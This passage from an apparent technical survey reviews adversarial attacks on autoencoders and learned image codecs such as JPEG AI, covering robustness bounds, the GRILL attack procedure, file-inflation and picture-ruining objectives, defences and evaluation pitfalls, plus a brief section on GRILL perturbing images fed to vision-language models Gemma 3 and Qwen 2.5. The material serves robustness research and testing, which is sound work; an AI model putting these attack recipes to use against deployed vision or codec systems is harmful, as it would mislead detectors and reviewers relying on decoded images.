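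They then rescaled the axes to make different image pairs comparable. On the horizontal axis, 0 means no change, and 1 is the distance between the original and the target, where the attacker could submit the target itself. On the vertical axis, 1 is the distance between the reconstruction and the target when the attacker changes nothing, and 0 is the distance between the target and the model's reconstruction of it, which is the best the model can do. The area under the curve is close to 1 if the reconstruction stays far from the target whatever the attacker does, and close to 0 if a tiny change is enough to bring it close.

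They measured this area for 20 image pairs from each of MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. They tested two simple VAEs and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds up the image in steps and can use an attention mechanism to work on one small window at a time. The scores below are the areas multiplied by 100 and averaged over the three datasets. Higher scores mean more resistance.

| Model | Steps | Attack on the latent code | Attack on the output |
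|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | – | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | – | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW without attention | 1 | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW with attention | 1 | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW without attention | 16 | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW with attention | 16 | 95 | 47 |

The best version of DRAW seems almost invulnerable to latent attacks, with a score of 95, but scores only 47 when the attack targets the output. The 16-step model without attention scores 75 against latent attacks and 26 against output attacks, where it does about as well as the simplest VAE. The extra 15 steps raised its latent score by 56 points but did not improve its output score.

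Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that both recurrence and attention make DRAW more resistant. The average score over both attacks supports this, at 71 for the best DRAW model and 26 for the simple VAE. But an attacker will use whichever attack works better, so the lower score in each row is the relevant one. With the lower scores, the gap narrows to 47 against 25. Their ranking of the datasets also depends on the attack. They call CelebA the hardest to attack, but it scores highest only against latent attacks, and by a margin within the statistical uncertainty. Over all attacks, MNIST scores 47 and CelebA 40.

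The latent attack may simply have failed on DRAW. Suppose an attacker cross-fades the original into the target without optimisation. If the autoencoder reproduces each blend faithfully, the output approaches the target at the same rate as the input, the curve is a straight diagonal, and the score is 50. A score of 95 would then mean the optimiser did much worse than cross-fading. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues did not try this, and DRAW may reproduce blends badly, so the comparison is only suggestive. They leave open what makes one model harder to attack than another.

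Rankings can also depend on where the attacker intervenes. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) altered the code after the encoder had produced it, as someone tampering with a transmission might. They used the same kind of area score, but with measures of image similarity that are closer to human perception than L2. Deterministic versions of the VAEs, trained with the same kind of objective but without sampling the codes, were more robust than the VAEs. When Tabacof and colleagues altered the input instead, VAEs did slightly better than ordinary autoencoders. The two comparisons are not equivalent, because ordinary autoencoders, unlike Lu and Chen's deterministic models, have no penalty that keeps their codes close to a chosen distribution. Lu and Chen's attacks also ran for only ten steps by default, so their scores may overstate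 the resistance of some models.

### r-robustness

A classifier's natural safety margin is the largest distance an attacker can move the input in any direction without changing the label. A VAE has no such margin, because any change to its input changes the output, and its randomly sampled codes make the output vary even without an attack.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, proposed a definition that allows for both problems. Someone first chooses a distance $r$ that counts as acceptable damage. A model $f$ is then $r$-robust to a perturbation $\delta$ if the output is more likely than not to stay within that distance:

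$$P\left(\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le r\right)>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The margin $R(x)$ is the largest size for which the VAE is $r$-robust to every smaller perturbation of the image $x$. Camuto and colleagues proved an approximate lower bound for it:

$$R(x)\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_r)}{\|J\|_F}$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest standard deviation that the encoder gives to any number in the code. $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the mean code changes with each pixel, and $\|J\|_F$ is its overall size. $p_r$ is the probability that, without an attack, the reconstruction stays within $r$ despite the random sampling of the code. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts this probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 1.64 for a probability of 0.95, zero for 0.5, and a negative number below that.

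The attacker's perturbation shifts the mean of the code. If the encoder adds a lot of noise, a small shift hardly changes the range of codes that the decoder receives. If the Jacobian is small, the shift itself is small.

More noise does not always help, though. With $\sigma_{\min}=0.1$, $p_r=0.95$ and $\|J\|_F=0.5$, the bound is 0.33. Doubling the noise would double the bound if nothing else changed, but noisier codes give worse reconstructions. If $p_r$ falls to 0.80 as a result, the bound rises only to 0.34. If $p_r$ falls below 0.5, the VAE is not $r$-robust even without an attacker.

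The bound uses a linear approximation of the encoder near the image, so it is exact only for perturbations small enough for that approximation to hold. It also assumes that the attacker affects the mean of the code and not its variance. Camuto and colleagues checked the second assumption by attacking the mean and variance separately, and found that attacks on the mean caused most of the damage.

When VAEs were trained on MNIST with a constant added to the encoder's standard deviation, their margins grew, as the theory predicts. A β-VAE multiplies the KL term in the training loss by a number β. Raising β increased the encoder's variance, shrank its Jacobian and also widened the margins, but too large a β ruins the reconstructions. Penalising the Jacobian directly also made the models worse at generating images.

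The noise affects the decoder too. In *Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto and Willetts (2022) showed that a larger encoder variance discourages the decoder from changing its output quickly as the code changes. During training, the decoder has to turn every code the noise might produce for a given input into roughly the same image, so it learns a smoother function.

### Guarantees before training

The Lipschitz constant is a formal measure of a function's smoothness. A function has Lipschitz constant $M$ if two outputs are never more than $M$ times as far apart as their inputs. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* describes how to build a chosen constant into the encoder and decoder, so that the guarantee is known before training starts.

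In a network with three layers and a Lipschitz constant of 5, each layer may stretch distances by at most a factor of the cube root of 5, about 1.71. The training procedure keeps every weight matrix orthonormal and replaces the usual activation function with one that sorts values within small groups, so neither can stretch distances. Each layer then multiplies its values by 1.71.

Let $a$ be the decoder's Lipschitz constant, $b$ that of the encoder's mean, and $\sigma$ a fixed vector of standard deviations for the code. If the reconstruction has to stay within $r$ with probability greater than $s$, the VAE withstands every perturbation with an L2 length below

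$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-s)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2-4\|\sigma\|_2^2}$$

The experiments on MNIST used $r=8$ and $s=0.5$, with $\|\sigma\|_2=0.1$ in one of the main comparisons. With both Lipschitz constants at 5, these settings guarantee a margin of 0.22. With both at 10, it falls to 0.05. (The paper derives a second bound and uses whichever is larger, but the second is smaller for these numbers.)

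No attack can break this guarantee, including future ones, but it covers only very small perturbations. On a 28 by 28 image whose pixels run from 0 to 1, an L2 length of 0.22 is a root-mean-square change of about 2 of 255 brightness steps. The latent attack by Kos and colleagues used perturbations 13 times as long on average, although against a different model. The guarantee also allows a lot of damage, since $r=8$ corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 73 steps in the reconstruction, and $s=0.5$ lets the reconstruction exceed that almost half the time.

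The paper acknowledges that the guarantees are often loose. In tests, the constrained VAEs usually withstood much larger perturbations than guaranteed, and they did better than a standard VAE. However, reconstruction quality fell as robustness rose. Constants below about 5 hurt the reconstructions too much, and above about 10 the models were no more robust than ordinary VAEs. All the tests used small, fully connected networks on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, so they do not show how much the constraint would degrade reconstructions of photographs.

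The estimates of the VAEs' actual robustness come from an attack designed to move the reconstruction as far as possible. According to the paper, these estimates hold "assuming no defects in the optimization".

### A defence that corrects the code

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, left the trained VAE unchanged and added a correction step between the encoder and the decoder that searches for codes that fit the input better. An altered picture of a seven still looks mostly like a seven, so a code that decodes to a zero fits it poorly. Searching for a better fit should therefore lead back towards a seven.

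The quality of an explanation $z$ is its posterior probability $p(z\mid x)$, which is proportional to $p(x\mid z)\,p(z)$. The decoder supplies $p(x\mid z)$, and $p(z)$ is the standard Gaussian, so the defender can compare any two codes. The defender searches for codes using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

1. Encode the picture to get a starting code.
2. Give the code a random momentum and let it move for a few small steps, like a ball on a surface whose valleys are the probable codes.
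3. Accept the new position with a probability that depends on the change in total energy, and otherwise return to the old one.
4. Repeat, then decode the final code.

Kuzina and colleagues also bound the distance between the corrected codes and the codes that the encoder would have produced for the unaltered image. The bound has three parts: one shrinks as the search runs longer, another reflects how badly the encoder approximates the true posterior even without an attack, and the third shrinks as the perturbation gets smaller. They proved this only in the limit of very small perturbations, so an engineer cannot use the result to predict how much protection to expect at a particular perturbation budget.

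The defence improved robustness on four image datasets without reducing performance on unaltered images. However, Kuzina and colleagues assumed that the attacker had access to the encoder but not to the added step, so these results do not cover adaptive attacks.

### Why an attack's gradient fades

*Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025, revised 2026) offers a reason why attacks on autoencoders can fail even when the model is vulnerable.

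Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which stretches some directions and shrinks others by factors called singular values. A matrix is ill-conditioned if its largest singular value is many times its smallest. Autoencoders are prone to ill-conditioning because the encoder has to discard information, and training can make it worse.

An attacker computes the gradient by working backwards through the same layers, so a layer that shrinks a direction by a factor of 1,000 also shrinks that part of the gradient by 1,000. Three such layers in a row shrink it by a factor of a billion.

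A small autoencoder shows the effect. Its input is two numbers, which the encoder copies into the code unchanged. The decoder multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0.001. This autoencoder would be useless, since it does not reproduce its input, but the arithmetic is easy to follow. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.1 and starts with a random change of 0.01 to both.

The attacker wants to maximise the squared distance between the new output and the old one:

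$$\Delta_{\text{out}}=(10\,\delta_1)^2+(0.001\,\delta_2)^2$$

At the starting point, the gradient is 2 for the first number and 0.00000002 for the second, so plain gradient ascent pushes $\delta_1$ to its limit of 0.1 and barely changes $\delta_2$.

GRILL, the attack that the paper proposes, multiplies the output distance by the distance between the codes. For this example the code distance is $\Delta_{\text{code}}=\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2$, and the product rule gives

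$$\nabla(\Delta_{\text{code}}\,\Delta_{\text{out}})=\Delta_{\text{code}}\,\nabla\Delta_{\text{out}}+\Delta_{\text{out}}\,\nabla\Delta_{\text{code}}$$

The second term is not backpropagated through the decoder, so the decoder cannot shrink it. At the starting point, $\Delta_{\text{code}}$ is 0.0002 with a gradient of 0.02 for each number, and $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ is 0.01. The combined gradient is 0.0006 for the first number and 0.0002 for the second. Their ratio has fallen from 100 million to 3, and the attack now moves both numbers to their limits.

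In this linear model, the decoder ignores the second number, so the faint gradient was correct and the output changes by about 1 with or without the extra movement.

A real decoder is not linear, so a direction that has little effect on its output near the original image may have a large effect further away. Suppose the decoder multiplies the change in the second number by 0.001 up to 0.05, and multiplies whatever exceeds 0.05 by 50. The plain attack does not reach that threshold and still changes the output by 1. The combined attack passes it and changes the output by 2.7. GRILL can therefore find damage that the plain attack misses, but only if the network has regions like this within the attacker's budget.

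Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient, such as PGD, would change the second number even in this example, because a tiny positive gradient is still positive. This helps less with images, where each pixel usually contributes to many directions at once, so the strongly amplified directions tend to determine the sign of its gradient.

### The full attack

In a deep network the weak layers can be anywhere, including in the encoder. GRILL therefore adds up the distances at all the intermediate layers and multiplies the sum by the output distance:

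$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRILL}}=\Delta_{\text{out}}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Delta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the distance between the outputs of layer $k$ for the altered and the original image, and $n$ is the number of layers. The main experiments used universal attacks, in which one perturbation has to work on every image. Each round goes as follows.

1. Add the current perturbation, which starts as faint random noise, to a batch of images.
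2. Run the original and the altered images through the model and record the distance between them at each layer.
3. Add up these distances and multiply the sum by the output distance.
4. Compute the gradient and update the perturbation with Adam, a common optimiser.
5. Clip every value that exceeds the L-infinity budget.

Layers close to the input pass back a usable gradient even if later layers do not. The output distance gives more weight to internal changes when the output has also moved, which keeps the attack directed at its goal. When the researchers removed the output distance and maximised the plain sum, the attack became weaker, especially on NVAE, the model with the most ill-conditioned layers.

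### What GRILL found

The researchers attacked five models: β-VAE, TC-VAE, NVAE, DiffAE and the masked autoencoder (MAE). TC-VAE is trained to keep the numbers in its code independent of each other. NVAE is a deep VAE with several levels of latent codes, and DiffAE uses a diffusion model as its decoder. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of an image.

The table gives the increase in output distortion, measured as an L2 distance, over the strongest existing attack tested. The paper does not give the scale of the pixel values, so the brightness steps are right only if pixels run from 0 to 1. If they run from −1 to 1, the steps are half as large.

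| Model | Ill-conditioning | L-infinity budget | Brightness steps out of 255 | Gain without a defence | Gain against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Severe, in many layers | 0.025–0.05 | 6–13 | 38–57% | up to 102% |
| DiffAE | Severe, in the last encoder layer | 0.21–0.30 | 54–77 | 14–16% | up to 15% |
| TC-VAE | Mild | 0.04–0.07 | 10–18 | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| β-VAE | Mild | 0.04–0.07 | 10–18 | about none | up to 78% |
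| MAE | Mild | 0.05–0.09 | 13–23 | about none | none |

DiffAE's perturbations are about six to eight times as large as NVAE's. On either scale, they would be plainly visible in most images, so the 14% to 16% gain is not evidence about imperceptible attacks. The paper also shows individual DiffAE images attacked with a budget of 0.08, where GRILL distorted the reconstruction more than the existing attack did, but gives no success rate for them.

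Without a defence, the gains follow the theory fairly well. They are largest for the worst-conditioned model and small or absent for the three well-conditioned ones. Gradient histograms on NVAE and DiffAE also support the theory, since the existing attacks' gradients clustered near zero and GRILL's did not. GRILL needed no more computation per step than the latent attack on these two models. TC-VAE fits the theory less well, because GRILL gained up to 13% there despite the model's mild conditioning. The paper takes this as a sign that GRILL also helps in some other way.

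The comparison on NVAE and DiffAE is incomplete because the researchers tested GRILL only against attacks on the latent code. They ran no output attacks because decoding takes a lot of computation in both models. On DRAW, the output attack was far stronger than the latent attack. An output attack on NVAE might have closed part of the 38% to 57% gap, or the fading gradient might have stopped it too.

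To test the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo defence, the researchers made both GRILL and the existing attacks adaptive by optimising them against the defended model. On NVAE, GRILL caused up to twice as much distortion as the existing attacks. It caused up to 78% more on the β-VAE, where it had no advantage without the defence. The researchers suggest that the defence, which works on the latent code, suppresses the existing attacks more than it suppresses GRILL, which also uses earlier layers.

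The defence still helped. Adaptive attacks caused less distortion than attacks on the undefended models, so a gain of 102% starts from a lower base. The researchers also chose the existing attack that had worked best without the defence, and did not report searching again for the one that worked best against it. Tramèr and colleagues criticised defenders for taking this kind of shortcut when testing their own work, and here it may exaggerate GRILL's advantage.

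### Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5

The researchers also tried GRILL on two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, both of which have many layers with singular values close to zero. They altered images and asked the models, "What is shown in this image?" On 300 samples with Gemma 3, GRILL changed the descriptions more than five existing attacks did, as measured by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts. For Qwen 2.5 they showed only examples because a full test would have required too many resources.

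The perturbation budgets were only 0.0005 to 0.0009 for Gemma 3 and 0.001 to 0.005 for Qwen 2.5. (The running text gives different limits for the examples and seems to have swapped the two models.) On a scale from 0 to 1, the Gemma 3 perturbations are less than a quarter of one brightness step. Saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round away most or all of the change, so an attacker would have to feed unrounded numbers directly into the model, which isn't possible through a camera or a web page.

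The GRILL paper calls these results preliminary. They show that the descriptions changed, but a lower similarity score can mean a false description or just a vaguer one. With larger budgets, the existing attacks caused comparable distortion, which suggests that fading gradients matter most when the attacker's budget is very small.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, because it demonstrates that a perturbation of a certain size does a certain amount of damage. A certificate, such as one based on Lipschitz constants, gives a lower bound. A failed attack gives neither, because a damaging perturbation may still exist that one optimiser, with one loss and a limited number of steps, did not find.

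At the budget where the gap was widest, the existing attack on the defended NVAE found only about half as much distortion as GRILL did, so anyone relying on it there would have underestimated the damage. GRILL's figures are also lower bounds, because it searches with gradients like the attacks it improves on, and because a universal perturbation is rarely the worst one for any particular image.

A failed attack is better evidence of robustness if the attack has been shown to work. Evaluators can test this by raising the perturbation budget until it is large enough to turn the original into the target. If the attack still cannot reach the target, the optimiser is at fault, because submitting the target itself would have succeeded. Evaluators can also check the gradients, since values clustered around zero suggest that the attack has stalled. It also helps to attack the latent code and the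 output separately and report the worse result instead of the average. These checks do not prove that a model is safe, but they would have cast doubt on DRAW's score of 95 before anyone mistook it for robustness.

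## Learned image compression and JPEG AI

A learned codec has an encoder and a decoder, like the autoencoders in the last two sections, plus steps that turn the code into a small file. The JPEG committee, which created the JPEG image format, now has a standard for a learned codec, called JPEG AI. The committee lists visual surveillance and autonomous vehicles among the standard's target applications.

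### From image to file and back

A learned codec works in four steps.

1. The analysis transform, a neural network $E$, turns the image $x$ into a latent representation $y=E(x)$.
2. Quantisation rounds the numbers in $y$, giving $\hat{y}=Q(y)$. Fine differences disappear here.
3. Entropy coding packs the rounded numbers into bits. A learned probability model predicts which values are likely, and likely values get short bit strings. This step loses nothing.
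4. The receiver unpacks the numbers, and the synthesis transform, a second network $G$, turns them into the decoded image $\hat{x}=G(\hat{y})$.

A value with predicted probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions make small files. Many codecs therefore first send a small extra code that the decoder uses to estimate how much each number in the main code is likely to vary. This arrangement is called a hyperprior. In JPEG AI, the extra code also helps to predict the numbers themselves (Esenlik, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *An Overview of the JPEG AI Learning-Based Image Coding Standard*). The encoder then compresses only the rounded difference between each number and its prediction, using a Gaussian model centred on zero for these differences. If the predicted standard deviation is 1, a difference of 0 takes 1.4 bits and a difference of 4 takes 12.1.

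Training minimises a weighted sum of file size and error, called the rate–distortion objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lambda\, r(\hat{y})+d(x,\hat{x})\right]$$

Here $r$ is the number of bits, $d$ is a distance between the original and the decoded image, and $\lambda$ sets how much error is acceptable to save one bit. Developers usually train several versions of the codec with different values of $\lambda$ to cover a range of file sizes.

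During training, developers replace the rounding with a smooth substitute, such as a little random noise. An attacker can reuse this substitute as the approximation that Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation needs.

### Which codecs are generative

Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues (2024) tested ten codecs in *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI*. Three have generative decoders in the strict sense. HiFiC is a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose decoder learns to fool a discriminator, as in the VAE-GAN. CDC decodes with a diffusion model, and QRes-VAE is a VAE with several levels of codes. The other seven, including JPEG AI, have the same encoder and decoder structure, but their developers train them to match the original image using few bits and don't use them to create new images.

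The boundary between generative and other learned codecs is blurry. The rate–distortion objective closely resembles the VAE loss, with the bit count in place of the KL term, and Esenlik and colleagues describe JPEG AI as a VAE with a hyperprior. However, in *NIC-RobustBench*, Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2026) count only HiFiC, CDC and QRes-VAE as generative and call the other codecs "discriminative", even though those also output images.

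### What the standard fixes

JPEG AI has five parts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the core coding system in September 2025. ISO (2026) published the file format the next April, the profiles in June, and the conformance tests in September. The profiles limit how much decoding capability a file can require. The fifth part is the reference software. The International Telecommunication Union, which develops the standard jointly with ISO, has published its edition of the software, and in June 2026 JPEG listed ISO's edition as being in publication.

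The JPEG AI standard specifies how to decode a file but allows any encoder whose files follow the required syntax and limits. A decoder can use one of three synthesis transforms, from a simple one for phones to a demanding one for high-end hardware, so the same file can produce up to three slightly different pictures. Two devices using the same transform may also produce different pictures, because their results must match exactly only through the end of entropy decoding. In July 2026 the committee was still working on bit-exact reconstruction across devices, as Pinheiro (2026) reports in *JPEG Column*.

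### Ruining the picture or inflating the file

Write $C$ for the whole codec and $x'=x+\delta$ for the altered image. An attacker who wants to ruin the decoded picture can solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \|C(x')-x'\|_2$$

An attacker who wants to inflate the file maximises the number of bits per pixel (BPP) instead:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \text{BPP}\left(Q(E(x'))\right)$$

The file-size attack moves the latent numbers towards values that are unlikely under the probability model, like the difference of 4 that took 12.1 bits to encode. It does not involve the synthesis transform. The decoded picture may look fine, but the file can exceed the network's capacity or arrive too late to be useful.

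In 2023, before the tests of JPEG AI, Tong Chen and Zhan Ma demonstrated attacks that distort the decoded picture, and Kang Liu and colleagues demonstrated attacks that enlarge the compressed file. *T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Liu's group made files up to 56 times as large.

The usual measure of picture damage starts from the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

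$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error in brightness steps. Higher is better. Kovalev and colleagues measure an attack by the drop

$$\Delta\text{PSNR}=\text{PSNR}(x,C(x))-\text{PSNR}(x',C(x'))$$

A drop of $\Delta$ decibels multiplies the squared error by $10^{\Delta/10}$. Suppose an attack lowers a codec's quality from its normal 36 dB to 24 dB. This 12 dB drop makes the squared error 15.8 times as large and raises the typical error per pixel value from 4 brightness steps to 16.

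Like the mean squared error, $\Delta$PSNR can be small even when the change is dangerous. If the codec normally reaches 36 dB and an attack erases only the pedestrian from the first section's example, $\Delta$PSNR is 1.7 dB.

The PSNR between $x'$ and $C(x')$ can also fall when the attack does no damage. Suppose the attacker adds a perturbation with a typical size of 8 steps and the codec removes it completely. The receiver gets the same picture as without the attack. But $C(x')$ now differs from $x'$ by the removed perturbation as well as the usual coding error, so the PSNR falls from 36 to about 29 dB and the attack seems to have reduced quality by 7 dB.

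Bychkov and colleagues therefore report a second measure, $\text{PSNR}(x,x')-\text{PSNR}(C(x),C(x'))$, which is positive if the codec enlarges the perturbation and negative if it shrinks it. They write this measure as $\Delta$ and the drop defined above as $\delta$, so anyone who matches symbols between the two papers will compare different quantities. Below, "quality loss" means the drop and "amplification" means the second measure.

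### JPEG AI compared with other codecs

Kovalev and colleagues ran six white-box attacks on versions 4.1, 5.1 and 6.1 of JPEG AI, all from 2023 and 2024, before the standard was published. The attacks included PGD, one from Chen and Ma's work on codecs, one that hides changes in fine detail and one that shifts colours. They used random noise as a baseline. The images came from four collections, including Cityscapes street scenes. The team computed each perturbation on the core network, then also tested it on the full codec with its extra filters switched on.

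JPEG AI was robust compared with the other codecs, and version 6.1 was more robust than 5.1. JPEG AI's high operating point, which uses a more complex decoder, was less robust than its base operating point. Two attacks that damaged Cheng2020, an older codec, had little effect on JPEG AI, but it was weaker against perturbations that changed only brightness. CDC, the diffusion codec, was the least robust.

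NIC-RobustBench, from an overlapping team, is broader. It covers 47 variants of ten codecs, including version 7.1 of JPEG AI, along with eight attacks and nine defences, and took about 25,000 GPU-hours. The table gives results for the attack on the decoded picture, averaged over attack methods and file sizes. Results are in points of VMAF, a learned quality score designed to agree with human viewers. Lower is better in both columns.

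| Codec | Amplification | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|
| MBT-2018 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Ballé hyperprior | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, high | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, base | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| ELIC | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| Cheng2020 (anchor) | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| QRes-VAE | 15.2 | 9.8 |
| HiFiC | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| CDC | 40.1 | 23.9 |

JPEG AI ranks in the middle on amplification, behind simpler codecs from 2018. In the later paper, its high operating point does better than its base one, which reverses the earlier result. The two papers tested different versions of the codec, so differences in either the codec or the test could explain the reversal.

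The three generative codecs have the highest amplification. Bychkov and colleagues suggest that these codecs encode the image as a whole, so a small change spreads throughout it, whereas the others work more locally. Model size could also explain the result for HiFiC and CDC, which are large, because the same study found a rank correlation of 0.72 between size and attack success. QRes-VAE did worse than ELIC despite being about the same size, which supports the whole-image explanation, but one pair of codecs is weak evidence.

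They also name $\|C(x')-x'\|_2$ as the objective that harms image quality most, but their VMAF scores are mixed. They compare this objective with one that pushes $C(x')$ away from $C(x)$, the decoded version of the unaltered image. The first does more damage as measured by quality loss for 12 of the 13 codec entries, while the second does more damage as measured by amplification for all 13. Each objective does more damage on the measure it resembles, so a codec tested with only one of them may look safer than it is.

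Robustness to one kind of attack is a poor predictor of robustness to the other. MBT-2018 resisted attacks on the picture but was the most vulnerable to attacks on file size. Kovalev and colleagues found that attacks aimed only at the picture also made files larger.

### Do the defences work?

Most of the defences in these studies change the image before compression and undo the change after decoding, for example by flipping it, shifting it or swapping its colour channels. Kovalev and colleagues tested six of these, as well as DiffPure, a diffusion model that cleans the input. Flipping, random shifts and a random mixture of transformations helped somewhat. In NIC-RobustBench, DiffPure and another purification network, DISCO, were the strongest defences, and flipping again did well.

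The success of flipping is suspicious. Both papers define an attack on a defended codec as one that optimises through the defence, and an attacker who knows that the system flips every image can compute a perturbation for the flipped image and flip it back. A fixed flip should therefore give almost no protection. Bychkov and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that perturbations do not transfer to the flipped image, which would be true if the attacker had ignored the flip.

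In many cases, the undefended codecs balanced quality and file size better than the defended ones, even on attacked images, because the cleaning networks added errors of their own.

### Smaller perturbations

T-MLA makes the perturbation hard to see by working on wavelet coefficients, which describe an image as coarse shapes plus detail at several scales. It replaces each coefficient $w$ with

$$\text{sign}(w)\,\log\left(e^{|w|}+n\right)$$

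where $n$ is the attacker's noise. With $n=0.03$, a coefficient of 0 moves by about 0.03 and a coefficient of 3, a strong edge, moves by only 0.0015. The attacker chooses a PSNR for the altered input and another for the decoded output, and the optimiser adjusts the noise until it reaches both.

Kalmykov and colleagues attacked two versions of Cheng2020 and also LIC-TCM, a newer codec that combines transformers with convolutional layers. On the anchor version of Cheng2020, their attack typically changed the input by 0.4 brightness steps (an average PSNR of 55.8 dB), and the decoded image had a typical error of 14 steps (25.0 dB). PGD changed the input more, by 2.5 steps, and did much more damage, with an output PSNR of 8.9 dB. Because the two attacks did such different amounts of damage, the comparison does not show how small a change PGD would need to bring the output to 25.0 dB.

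The paper's conclusion gives the damage as a drop of 25 to 30 dB, which appears to be the PSNR of the altered input minus that of the output. A codec loses quality without any attack, so the drop should be measured from the PSNR of its normal output. If that PSNR were 35 dB, the attack would have lowered it by 10 dB, which multiplies the squared error by 10, whereas a drop of 30 dB would multiply it by 1,000.

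As with GRILL's tiny perturbations, saving the altered image as an 8-bit file could undo part of the attack, because the published algorithm does not round pixel values to whole brightness steps.

### Replacing a full-size image

The attacks described so far only degrade the decoded image. Kos and colleagues had made small autoencoders decode a different image altogether, but it was unclear whether this would be easier or harder with larger images. In *Control Your View*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that PGD can replace the decoded image for 28 by 28 pixel digits but fails on 768 by 512 pixel photographs.

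Liang and colleagues trace PGD's failure to how accurately codecs reproduce images. A good codec returns nearly what it receives, so the gradient points from the original towards the target. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, the target has 200, and the attack may change the pixel by at most 20. PGD moves the pixel to 120, the codec decodes it as about 120, and the attack stalls. To go further, the attacker has to find one of the narrow regions where the codec's output differs greatly from its input. Large steps help to find such a region but then overshoot it, so Liang and colleagues start with large steps and halve them at regular intervals.

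The targeted attack by Liang and colleagues worked on four codecs, none of them JPEG AI, with a budget of about 20 brightness steps, more than twice the 8 common in work on classifiers. With a budget of 25 steps and the longest runs, the decoded images reached 18 to 23 dB relative to the target, a typical error of 18 to 31 steps. These images showed the target's broad structure but were not faithful copies. Some attacks took 40,000 iterations, and Liang and colleagues compare the computation needed for one image to that of training a small model. They used only two target images.

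The compressed files also grew. For the codec LALIC, the average bitrate rose from 0.11 to 2.6 bits per pixel, or from about 5 to 129 kilobytes for a photograph of this size. Another codec, HiFi-VRIC, failed to finish encoding the altered images within five minutes. Monitoring file sizes or encoding times might reveal an attack like this even if nobody notices the perturbation.

### Does compression remove the perturbation?

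Because compression discards fine detail, it might remove a perturbation aimed at the classifier or detector behind the codec.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed codecs in front of a ResNet-50 image classifier and tested it with attacks that took the codec into account. When the attacks could change the image by up to 4 brightness steps, the classifier's accuracy was 5% with ordinary JPEG, 1% with a learned hyperprior codec and 12% with HiFiC. With MRIC, a codec with an adjustable level of realism, accuracy was 27% at the low setting and 39% at the high one. With changes of up to 16 steps, accuracy was below 8% for every codec. These results may overstate the codecs' robustness, because the attacks ran for only 10 iterations by default.

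HiFiC did better than the hyperprior codec here but was among the most vulnerable codecs in NIC-RobustBench. The results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. Räber and colleagues argue that a realistic decoder hides the perturbation by inventing plausible detail. A classifier can still recognise a tree with invented leaves, but the leaves count as errors when the image is compared with the original.

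Compression can even help an attacker. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) found that perturbations applied to the compressed representation were much more effective against classifiers than perturbations of the same nominal size applied to pixels. Their explanation is that compression removes information, which leaves images closer to the boundary between two labels. However, perturbations of the same nominal size may look different in the two representations.

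### White-box access and transfer

Almost all of these attacks assume full access to the codec. Liang and colleagues justify this by arguing that codecs are public standards whose weights anyone can obtain. That is true of the JPEG AI decoder, but the perturbation has to pass through the encoder first, and a manufacturer can keep its encoder private. Esenlik and colleagues write that practical applications rarely use the reference software directly. An attacker may therefore have to compute the perturbation on the reference encoder and hope that it also works on the manufacturer's.

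Some perturbations made for one codec or setting also work on others. Kovalev and colleagues found high transfer between different file-size settings of the same JPEG AI version, especially from smaller files to larger ones, and some transfer between versions. Bychkov and colleagues saw the same pattern within other codec families and weaker transfer between families. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a survey, concludes that perturbations made on a substitute codec may work on an unseen one. Kalmykov and colleagues did not test transfer.

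Bychkov and colleagues also tried two standard black-box attacks that use no substitute codec. Both did negligible damage with 10,000 queries per image, though the researchers leave open whether a better method exists. In all the codec attacks described here, as in those by Kos and colleagues, the researchers altered image files rather than the scene in front of a camera.

### What the detector and the reviewer receive

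The detector and anyone who reviews the recording after an accident usually have only the decoded image, so they can't compute the quality loss. The sender can compute it by decoding its own file and comparing the result with the input.

Kovalev and colleagues found that quality losses often came from false colours, which a person might notice. These colours would not prove an attack, because learned codecs sometimes fail on ordinary photographs too. Bychkov and colleagues show a natural failure of JPEG AI that resembles an attacked image.

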